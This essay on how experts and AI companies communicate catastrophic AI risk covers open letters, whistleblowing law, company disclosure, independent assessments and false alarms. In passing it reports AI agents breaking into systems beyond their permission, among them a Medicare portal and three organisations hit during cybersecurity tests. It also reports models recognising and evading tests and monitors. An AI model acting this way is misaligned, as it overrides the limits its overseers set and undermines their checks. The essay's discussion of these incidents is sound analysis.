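The same thing could happen with AI. Developers train AI models on data and often can't explain the result, but someone who thinks programmers write a model line by line, as they would a tax calculator, will hear "we don't know why it did that" as an admission of incompetence. Likewise, someone who assumes that scientists' percentages come from measurements will give Hubinger's 10% an authority he never claimed for it.

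One reply is that experts can correct the false picture as they go, often with a single sentence: "Nobody programmed this behaviour, and we are still learning how to look inside these systems." John could answer that most people will never hear that sentence. A better reply is that secrecy does serious damage when it is exposed. An inquiry into the emails found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty but criticised them for not being open enough. If they had explained their graphs earlier, the emails would have revealed less. Experts who hide the untidy parts of their work also rely on nobody leaking them, which is risky at an AI company whose employees post on X.

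The experiments on uncertainty also weaken the general case against openness. The harm from disclosing uncertainty turned out to be small, at least for ordinary statistics, although van der Bles and colleagues quote other researchers who claim that the drive for transparency about uncertainty "does more harm than good". John is right about the narrower point that an expert cannot fulfil a duty of honesty by releasing everything and leaving the public to make sense of it.

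### What a signature on an open letter asserts

Experts who don't want to speak alone often sign a joint statement. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed one saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement gave no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it honestly. When others were dismissing the risk as science fiction, it was worth knowing that the signatories took it seriously. But readers couldn't infer from the statement that the signatories expected extinction or agreed on how to prevent it.

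In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 50,000 people signed it within two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it.

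They had signed for other reasons. Some wanted regulators to pay attention, and others wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Benjamin Rosman, another computer scientist, said that you never agree with everything in such a document, but that on average he shared its sentiment. Thirty-seven contributions are too few to show how common these views were among all the signatories, but they do show that a signature may be weak evidence of what the signatory believes.

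Rosman's standard is reasonable for details, but it does not cover Vardi's case, because the public assumes that signatories accept the main claim and support the main request. An expert who signs mainly to attract attention lends authority to a statement they would not make themselves. The number of signatures then exaggerates how many experts hold the view, and journalists repeat that number for years.

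Another statement, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, it said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. Someone could sign it without believing that development should slow down now, so Amodei's signature does not show whether he believes that.

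Organisers of a public letter could make signatures more informative by letting each person add a line giving their main reason for signing and any serious reservation. An expert whose line would contradict the letter should not sign it.

### A warning redrafted

Hubinger's post was about 50 words long. A more useful version would need roughly 150 words to state the danger, the basis for that claim, the disagreement about it, and something the listener can do. In the draft below, the points about testing and a shared pace come from Coxon, and the request for outside checks is new, so Hubinger would have to agree with all three before signing it.

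> I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. Today's models pose little risk of this, but I am worried about future systems that can improve themselves. I lead alignment science at Anthropic, and we do not yet have a plan for keeping such systems under control. Models can already tell when we are testing them, which makes our tests less reliable. The 10% is my own judgement, and nobody can measure it. Many informed people think it is far too high. In a 2022 tournament, half of a group of skilled forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 0.4%. No company wants to slow down alone, but governments could help them slow down together. You can ask your representative whether they would make companies show outside experts how they will control a self-improving system before they build one. You can also ask Anthropic to publish the plan it has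 so far.

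## Disclosure by AI companies and their employees

Hubinger kept his job after saying publicly that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence. An employee who published the test results behind such a worry could expect to be fired, because staff at AI companies promise to keep those results confidential. The promise also protects customers' data, expensive research and methods that would help an attacker. But the company decides what counts as confidential, and it profits from the technology that worries the employee. Many employees also own shares, so a warning may cost them money even if nobody punishes them for it.

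A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger outside the normal chain of command. Philosophers who write about whistleblowing usually have in mind someone who has found a hidden defect or a fraud, but an AI researcher who fears a catastrophe in 2035 may have found neither.

### Two accounts of whistleblowing

The philosopher Richard De George worked out his account in the early 1980s, partly by studying the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought an employee may go public when three conditions hold:

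1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, the employee has tried every other channel inside the company, including the board where possible.

Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that doing so will bring about the necessary change. The chance of success must be worth the personal risk. De George concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public.

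Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this does not describe real whistleblowers, who often prevent no harm and ruin themselves in the attempt. His example was Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who had argued against launching *Challenger*. The crew was dead by the time Boisjoly told a presidential commission what had happened, and Davis thought he was refusing to be complicit. On this account, employees must reveal what they know when they learned it through work they do voluntarily, and when they believe both that the organisation is committing a serious moral wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true. Davis does not require that speaking out have any chance of preventing harm.

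Davis's account, unlike De George's, does not cover people who learn of a danger they did not contribute to. We would still expect a cleaner who finds a memo about a lethal defect to tell someone.

### An employee who has only a forecast

Suppose an engineer who trains models at an AI company thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's future systems will cause a catastrophe. Nobody has broken a rule, and the engineer's managers have heard the argument and disagree.

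De George's first condition, that the product *will* do serious harm, is not met if read literally, but that reading is too strict because it would also protect a company selling a drug with a 10% chance of killing each patient. If a serious risk is enough, the engineer may speak after trying the internal channels. The engineer would rarely have a duty to speak, though, because documents might prove that a model failed a test but could hardly prove that a 10% estimate of the risk is correct. Awkwardly, this means that builders have a weaker duty to reveal a technology's dangers when it is less well understood, because the dangers are harder to document.

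Davis's account requires the engineer to identify a wrong, and a forecast of catastrophe does not do that. But if the argument from consent is right, a company wrongs people by exposing them to a serious risk without telling them, even if the catastrophe never comes. Instead of making a prediction about 2035, the engineer can then make a claim about the company's present conduct, which emails could prove: "Our managers privately think this could kill everyone, and they tell the public it is safe." The engineer also helps to build the systems, so Davis's complicity condition is easy to meet. The condition is harder to apply to a safety researcher, who may reduce the danger but also make a reckless company look careful.

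Engineers at AI companies should ask whether they know anything outsiders don't that would change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk. A forecast based on published arguments is rarely confidential, and sharing it is ordinary expert communication. Deciding whether to share is harder when the forecast depends on an unpublished result.

### Whom to tell, and what the law protects

An employee with a concern normally raises it inside the company first and goes further only if nobody acts, because each step reaches more people and makes a mistake more harmful. Some will want a second opinion first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, founded in Berlin by Karl Koch, runs a service called Third Opinion that puts insiders in touch with independent experts anonymously, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. It also campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing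 policies, which would let staff read the rules before they need them.

The table compares an employee's protection at each step under California's SB 53 and the European Union's whistleblower directive. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026.

| Step | California, SB 53 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal channel | Protected; large developers must offer an anonymous channel | Protected |
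| Board | Directors must receive the channel's reports at least quarterly | Protected as an internal report |
| Regulator | Protected if made to the state attorney general or a federal authority | Protected |
| Legislator | Not named | Treated like the press |
| Press | Not protected | Protected if the authorities fail to act, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent |

SB 53 is unusual because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A 10% estimate alone would probably not be specific enough, but a test showing that a model can evade its monitors might be. More importantly, these protections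 cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so SB 53 would probably not have protected him even if he had gone to the attorney general instead of posting on X.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident but contains no whistleblower protection of its own. Employees must rely on the state's general labour law, which protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In Europe, employees are protected only if they report an actual or likely breach of the rules, so an engineer would have to argue, for example, that the company had not assessed its model's risks properly.

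The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps if enacted. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports to Congress, and stop companies from using contracts to waive those rights. The lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI do not think their own statutes are enough. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on developers to agree immediately on a common pace, arguing that coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

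No American law specifically protects an AI employee who goes to the press about a danger. An employee who has exhausted the other steps may still be right to do so, but should describe the danger without explaining how to cause it, as in coordinated disclosure.

### Staff who speak together

In early 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the condition and released former employees from it.

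The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that whistleblower law mostly covered illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to permit criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after the other routes had failed. SB 53 later gave some employees part of what the letter requested, but not the protection for going public.

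"Pacing the Frontier", the letter of 28 July 2026, warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people can understand or control, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

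The number of signatures is weaker evidence of what staff think than it looks. Anthropic endorsed the letter publicly and its chief executive signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees risk very little by signing what their chief executive has signed, and may feel pressure to do so. The 2026 signatories were also asking the US government to act, rather than asking their employers to change as the 13 people did in 2024. The letter is better evidence of what the companies were willing to say, and makes it harder for them to dismiss the danger later.

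In September, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, recorded current and former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers on video for a project called frominside.ai, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who had signed the 2024 letter, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI described the companies as racing "kind of blindfolded".

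Nobody can check those judgements against a document. But participants also reported that companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, and Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that the company had been growing more siloed. This testimony is more valuable than the judgements because outsiders can't observe a company's internal culture, though Campbell's account is two years old. Palisade was looking for worried people, so the videos are not evidence of how common the worry is. Kokotajlo told Reuters that many former colleagues had contacted him privately since the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, more people are worried than appeared on camera, but he is a committed critic describing private conversations that outsiders can't check.

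The interviews also included disagreement with the employers, which the July letter did not. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how hard it is to slow down alone and "could just stop unilaterally".

### The Medicare breach

If companies disclosed more themselves, fewer employees would have to choose between keeping a promise of confidentiality and following their consciences. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework, describe its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU AI Act requires developers of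 the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

None of these rules guarantees that the victim of an incident will hear about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but nobody told the Australian government until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

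The breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California. The definition mostly covers incidents in which someone is hurt, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. That is too narrow, because nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes and near misses are some of the best evidence available. A regulator who hears only about injuries won't learn of most near misses. Australia's own data-breach law is aimed mainly at organisations that hold people's data, and they may not know that an AI agent has been inside their systems.

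OpenAI's moral duty to give warning was clearer than its legal one. It had created the hazard, so it owed a warning to the people who could be harmed. The seriousness of the delay depends partly on when the company realised what its agent had done, but it could have sent a first notice before finishing its investigation. A message such as "One of our agents entered this portal in June, we do not yet know what it read, please keep your logs" would have let the government start its own checks.

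Companies also have to look for incidents before they can report them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and urged other developers to search too. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for publishing what it found, but the timing suggests that it might not have found the intrusions if OpenAI had kept quiet.

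### What investors hear

The law requires companies to be more candid with investors than with anyone else. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic planned to warn buyers of its shares that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks of the investment. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether an uncertain event matters to investors depends on its probability weighed against its size, which is close to Jeffrey's rule for the vaccine. Companies may therefore need to include even a small chance of a catastrophe in a prospectus.

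Investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk but hardly ever for listing one needlessly, so lawyers list everything. The sentence about existential risk is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, and it gives no probability. Amodei's public statements were more specific. In September he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

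A prospectus can still help people who will never own shares, because a misleading one may give employees a documented legal violation to report when they previously had only a forecast of harm. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, to proceed because the company had described a security problem as a possibility after one had already occurred. An AI developer would risk the same claim if it warned investors that its agents "could" break into other people's systems when they already had. An employee who knows that a filing is misleading can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. Once a company is listed, its employees are also protected from retaliation if they report suspected shareholder fraud to a member of Congress.

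Different audiences may also get different versions of the same fact. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which the company gave a best estimate of just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording is literally true of 1.97, but a reader would have imagined a considerably lower figure.

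The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for this kind of AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

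### What METR could vouch for

METR published a second, larger study on the same day as its review. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3, and METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

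METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic was entitled to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended it because the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is an information hazard. But both reasons favour the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed a given passage to protect the public or its profits. Anthropic could help by labelling each redaction with its reason.

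METR told readers that they must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. How much they can rely on it depends on the claim.

An assessor can state without qualification what it had access to. METR disclosed that it saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and that it held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. It also disclosed that Anthropic had withheld a few relevant items altogether. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the list at length.

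METR can also vouch for its calculations, but not for the data, which Anthropic supplied. It estimated from benchmark scores that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. METR could not rule out that someone had left out an inconvenient model. Two Anthropic researchers also collected data and did some of the analysis, which is probably unavoidable but makes the assessment less independent.

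METR's interpretation of the evidence deserves the least confidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the study shared the headline conclusion. METR also reported no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and METR's opinion had changed several times as new information arrived, so the finding is best treated as only the considered opinion of well-informed people.

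There are reasons to take the opinion seriously. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access and free use of their models. It depends on that access, which might tempt it to be lenient, but in May it publicly criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for failing to support its conclusion (METR, 2026). According to thezvi, its researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

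The right to publish matters even more than the redactions. Suppose assessors find serious problems at 30 companies out of 100, and the companies block 24 of those 30 reports but none of the favourable ones. The public sees 76 reports, of which six, or 8%, are critical. If the assessors may announce that a company blocked a report, the public also learns that 24 reports were blocked.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They reported that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, which is reassuring about that review. But if Anthropic had used its veto, nobody would have read such a report.

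Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic announced better terms for METR days later. Six METR employees now work inside the company. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and must keep its redactions narrow, and METR may dispute redactions in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

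Embedded assessors could also give worried employees a new way to raise concerns without going to a regulator or the press. METR has asked companies to allow private interviews with staff for assessments like these. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, another evaluator, is more restrictive. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to attest. If an engineer told Apollo about a concealed danger, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

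Readers cannot check an assessor's conclusion against evidence the assessor has agreed to withhold, however honest the assessor is. A public body allowed to read the full report could at least check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without revealing details that would help competitors. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report.

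## False alarms and corrections

If experts correctly give each of 20 catastrophes a 5% chance, on average 19 will not happen. Most justified warnings about unlikely disasters will therefore look mistaken afterwards. Strictly, an alarm is false only if the danger was not real, as with Marsden's asteroid, and not if a real danger happened not to strike. But people rarely draw that distinction, and experts know this.

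### The fear of blame

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants on why people hold back warnings. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could recommend a $10 billion vaccine, which would prevent millions of deaths if the virus appeared and waste the money if it did not. Half were asked to imagine warning under their own names, and half anonymously. On a seven-point scale, the anonymous group was more willing to warn (an average of 5.25, against 4.56 in the named group) and less worried about blame (2.90, against 4.12).

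Another study asked some of its 539 participants to imagine a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others a storm with a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but people feared blame more when warning about the unlikely storm, and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. In a survey by the same team, 500 AI researchers also expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely, severe risk from AI than about a likely, moderate one.

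Experts have good reason to fear being blamed for false alarms. Study participants judged a decision to warn as less justifiable when the danger did not materialise, even though the warner could not have known that it wouldn't. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake, which psychologists call outcome bias.

These people were only imagining that they had to give a warning, and the effects were moderate. Even the named participants in the virus study were, on average, slightly more willing than unwilling to speak. But people were also more reluctant when nobody else had given a warning yet, so the fear most affects an expert who is the only one to know something.

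Blame is even more lopsided when a danger could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to criticise experts who had said nothing. Volcanologists have a reason to speak as well as a reason to keep quiet, because they can be criticised for failing to warn. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that failures to warn in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand drew lasting criticism, whereas people later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, in Guadeloupe, to have been justified although the feared eruption never came.

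Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts warn anonymously through an institution that would publish their estimates, evidence and type of expertise. Anonymity would reduce accountability. Readers could not check for conflicts of interest, and someone who had raised ten baseless alarms would appear to be ten different experts. The institution could reduce this problem by checking credentials and giving each expert a permanent pseudonym, so that outsiders could follow each expert's record without knowing the expert's name. In a small field, though, colleagues might guess who the expert was.

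Another suggestion, asking experts at regular intervals to list every risk they see, however unlikely, seems a better default than anonymity. Experts can usually give their names when they are answering a routine question rather than raising an alarm. Anonymity would then be reserved for people who could lose their jobs. Experts can also protect themselves by stating how likely the danger is, since study participants blamed a warner less, and trusted them more, if the warner had said the danger was unlikely.

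### What repeated false alarms do to trust

Most research on repeated false alarms concerns the weather. Meteorologists use "false alarm" more loosely, to mean any warning that is not followed by the predicted event.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) partly defends the shepherd boy. Suppose answering his call costs the villagers $60 in lost work, and a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. The villagers should then come whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. A boy who followed this rule would be doing his job perfectly even if up to nine in ten of his cries were false alarms.

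Real people respond less to warnings as false alarms become more common, and Roulston and Smith modelled this effect. In the simplest version of their model, the share of people who respond equals the minimum probability at which forecasters issue a warning. If protection is very cheap and every forecast probability is equally common, the effect raises the best threshold for warning from near zero to 58%.

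The benefit of keeping quiet until fairly sure depends on how often forecasters are nearly certain. When Roulston and Smith modelled rare events and a public with little patience for false alarms, raising the threshold for warnings cut expected losses by less than 5%. An AI expert who waited until they thought extinction was 58% likely before warning of it would probably never warn anyone. Like Jeffrey, Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters give the probability and let people decide for themselves.

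*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared the two remedies in an experiment, described in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014). Students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students received computer advice to salt at a 10% chance of freezing, and others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Between 53% and 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms.

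The students who received the most false alarms generally did worst. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve decisions, trust or compliance. Showing students the probability of frost beside the advice worked better. At the 20% threshold, students who saw the probability followed the advice more often, and their average expected cost fell from $1,050 to $991 a night. Perfect decisions would have cost $920.

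Evidence from real disasters is mixed. Simmons and Sutter's 2009 study, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that across the United States, tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent local warnings had more often been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. In the south-eastern states, however, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took shelter. In Carnation, Washington, where sirens had repeatedly and falsely signalled a dam failure, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the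 next warning.

Only some of this carries over to dangers that have never occurred. The students saw frost on 18 of their 60 nights, so they could learn how good the advice was. No warning of human extinction has come true, and nobody would be alive to notice if one did, so careful experts and cranks have the same false alarm ratio of 100%. Unlike a p(doom), the frost forecasts also came from a reliable method. The advice to state a probability carries over best, because Caviola and colleagues found that stating one also helped people who had warned about a single unlikely risk.

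### Why a quiet decade proves so little

Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and another gives 0.4%. If the decade passes quietly, the worried expert had given that outcome a probability of 0.900 and the calmer one had given it 0.996. The odds in favour of the worried expert therefore change by a factor of

0.900/0.996 ≈ 0.90.

After a decade without a catastrophe, a listener who began by trusting the two experts equally should put 47% on the worried one instead of 50%. If both experts repeated their forecasts every ten years, it would take about 23 such decades to move the odds to ten to one against the worried expert. A single quiet decade would count much more heavily against someone who had said 99%, cutting the odds in their favour about a hundredfold.

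People who issue many warnings cannot keep excusing the failed ones by pointing out that they gave a low probability. Someone who issues 60 unrelated warnings, each with a 5% chance, should expect about three to come true. If the estimates were accurate, the chance that none would come true is only about 5%, so a warner with that record was probably exaggerating, though it could be chance. Critics should therefore judge a frequent warner on the whole record instead of ridiculing each warning as it expires.

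Even if a catastrophe can happen only once, listeners can score an expert's predictions about earlier events. Suppose the worried expert had given a 60% chance that an AI agent would break into another company's systems by a certain date, and the calmer one had given 10%. If it happens, the odds shift sixfold towards the worried expert, and it would take nearly 18 decades without a catastrophe to undo that shift. This works only if both experts wrote down their predictions beforehand. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a forecast that could be proved wrong, but criticizes the company for making no intermediate predictions.

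"AI 2027", a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, checked its predictions for 2025. They had predicted a score of 85% on a programming test by the middle of 2025 and annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI. The best model scored 74.5%, and OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion. Overall, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to 75%.

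They graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. They also admitted an error in one of their original graphs. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 66% as fast as the faulty graph showed and 104% as fast as in a typical run of their model. They published both figures, so readers can choose which to judge them by.

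Accurate predictions of benchmark results show that a forecaster understands how fast AI is improving. They are much weaker evidence that the forecaster is right about whether AI will kill anyone, because someone could predict every benchmark correctly and still misjudge the danger. Predictions about how a catastrophe would happen are more relevant to that question. For example, an expert who argued years ago that models would learn to recognise safety tests has since been proved right, and many arguments for catastrophe include that step.

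Critics can also examine a forecast's reasoning before its outcome is known. In 2025, a critic found several mistakes in the "AI 2027" timelines model. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to fix most of them and paid the critic $500, though they continued to defend their main conclusion.

### Warnings that prevent the disaster

A warning is even harder to evaluate when people act on it, because an effective response makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose the 10% forecast persuaded governments to adopt controls that, if the forecast was right, cut the risk to 1%. The probability of a decade without a catastrophe was then 0.990 if the worried expert was right and 0.996 if the calmer one was, so such a decade is almost no evidence for either expert over the other.

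Experts can partly solve this by stating what their forecasts assume. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically feasible, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. If governments slow development, a later date will not count against the forecast. But this assumption also gives a mistaken forecaster an excuse, since almost any delay could be blamed on somebody's caution.

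When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, traces of the danger itself can help show whether the warning was justified. Before 2000, programmers repaired many computer systems that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January. The lack of failures did not show whether the repairs had been necessary, but anyone could inspect the old code and see the fault. An AI expert who calls for a new safeguard should likewise say what it is supposed to catch. If it catches nothing in years of honest use, that is some evidence that the danger was smaller than the expert thought.

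### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Experts who fear being blamed for a false alarm may be tempted to reassure people instead, which can be a worse mistake. In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes alarmed residents of L'Aquila, in central Italy. The government's Major Risks Commission met there on 31 March. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, said publicly that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure (DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*). Many scientists think that idea is wrong. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people, and relatives said the reassurance had persuaded victims to stay indoors.

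In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. Many scientists protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but Billi had found the commission's assessment of the risk superficial. In a 943-page explanation, he also condemned the defendants' "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation", according to Physics World. Rosen (2014) reports that a wiretap had implicated De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso, in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public.

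On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the commission's statements and people's decisions to stay indoors (Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). They also argued that only De Bernardinis had publicly endorsed the theory about relieving pressure, in an interview before the meeting (*Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*). In November 2014 the appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's Supreme Court upheld both decisions a year later. The six had said only that the chance of a major earthquake was unchanged, but De Bernardinis had wrongly reassured the public.

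The courts therefore held an official responsible for giving people unfounded reassurance, but in the end they held nobody responsible for failing to predict the earthquake. That is a sensible limit for criminal law, but experts should hold themselves to a higher standard. The commission's meeting lent authority to what De Bernardinis had said. Any member who knew of the interview could have told reporters, "These tremors do not make a large earthquake less likely. One is improbable this week, but we cannot rule it out." They should have done so under the code that David King presented in 2007, under which scientists should not allow others to be misled.

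### How to correct or withdraw a warning

An expert whose warning has not come true should first work out why, because only some warnings need withdrawing.

| What happened | What to tell people |
|---|---|
| The evidence never supported the warning | That you were wrong, and where the mistake was |
| New evidence has changed the probability | The old figure, the new one and the evidence |
| Nothing has happened, but the probability is the same | The figure again, and that a quiet period was always likely |
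| Other people exaggerated the warning | What you said and what you did not |

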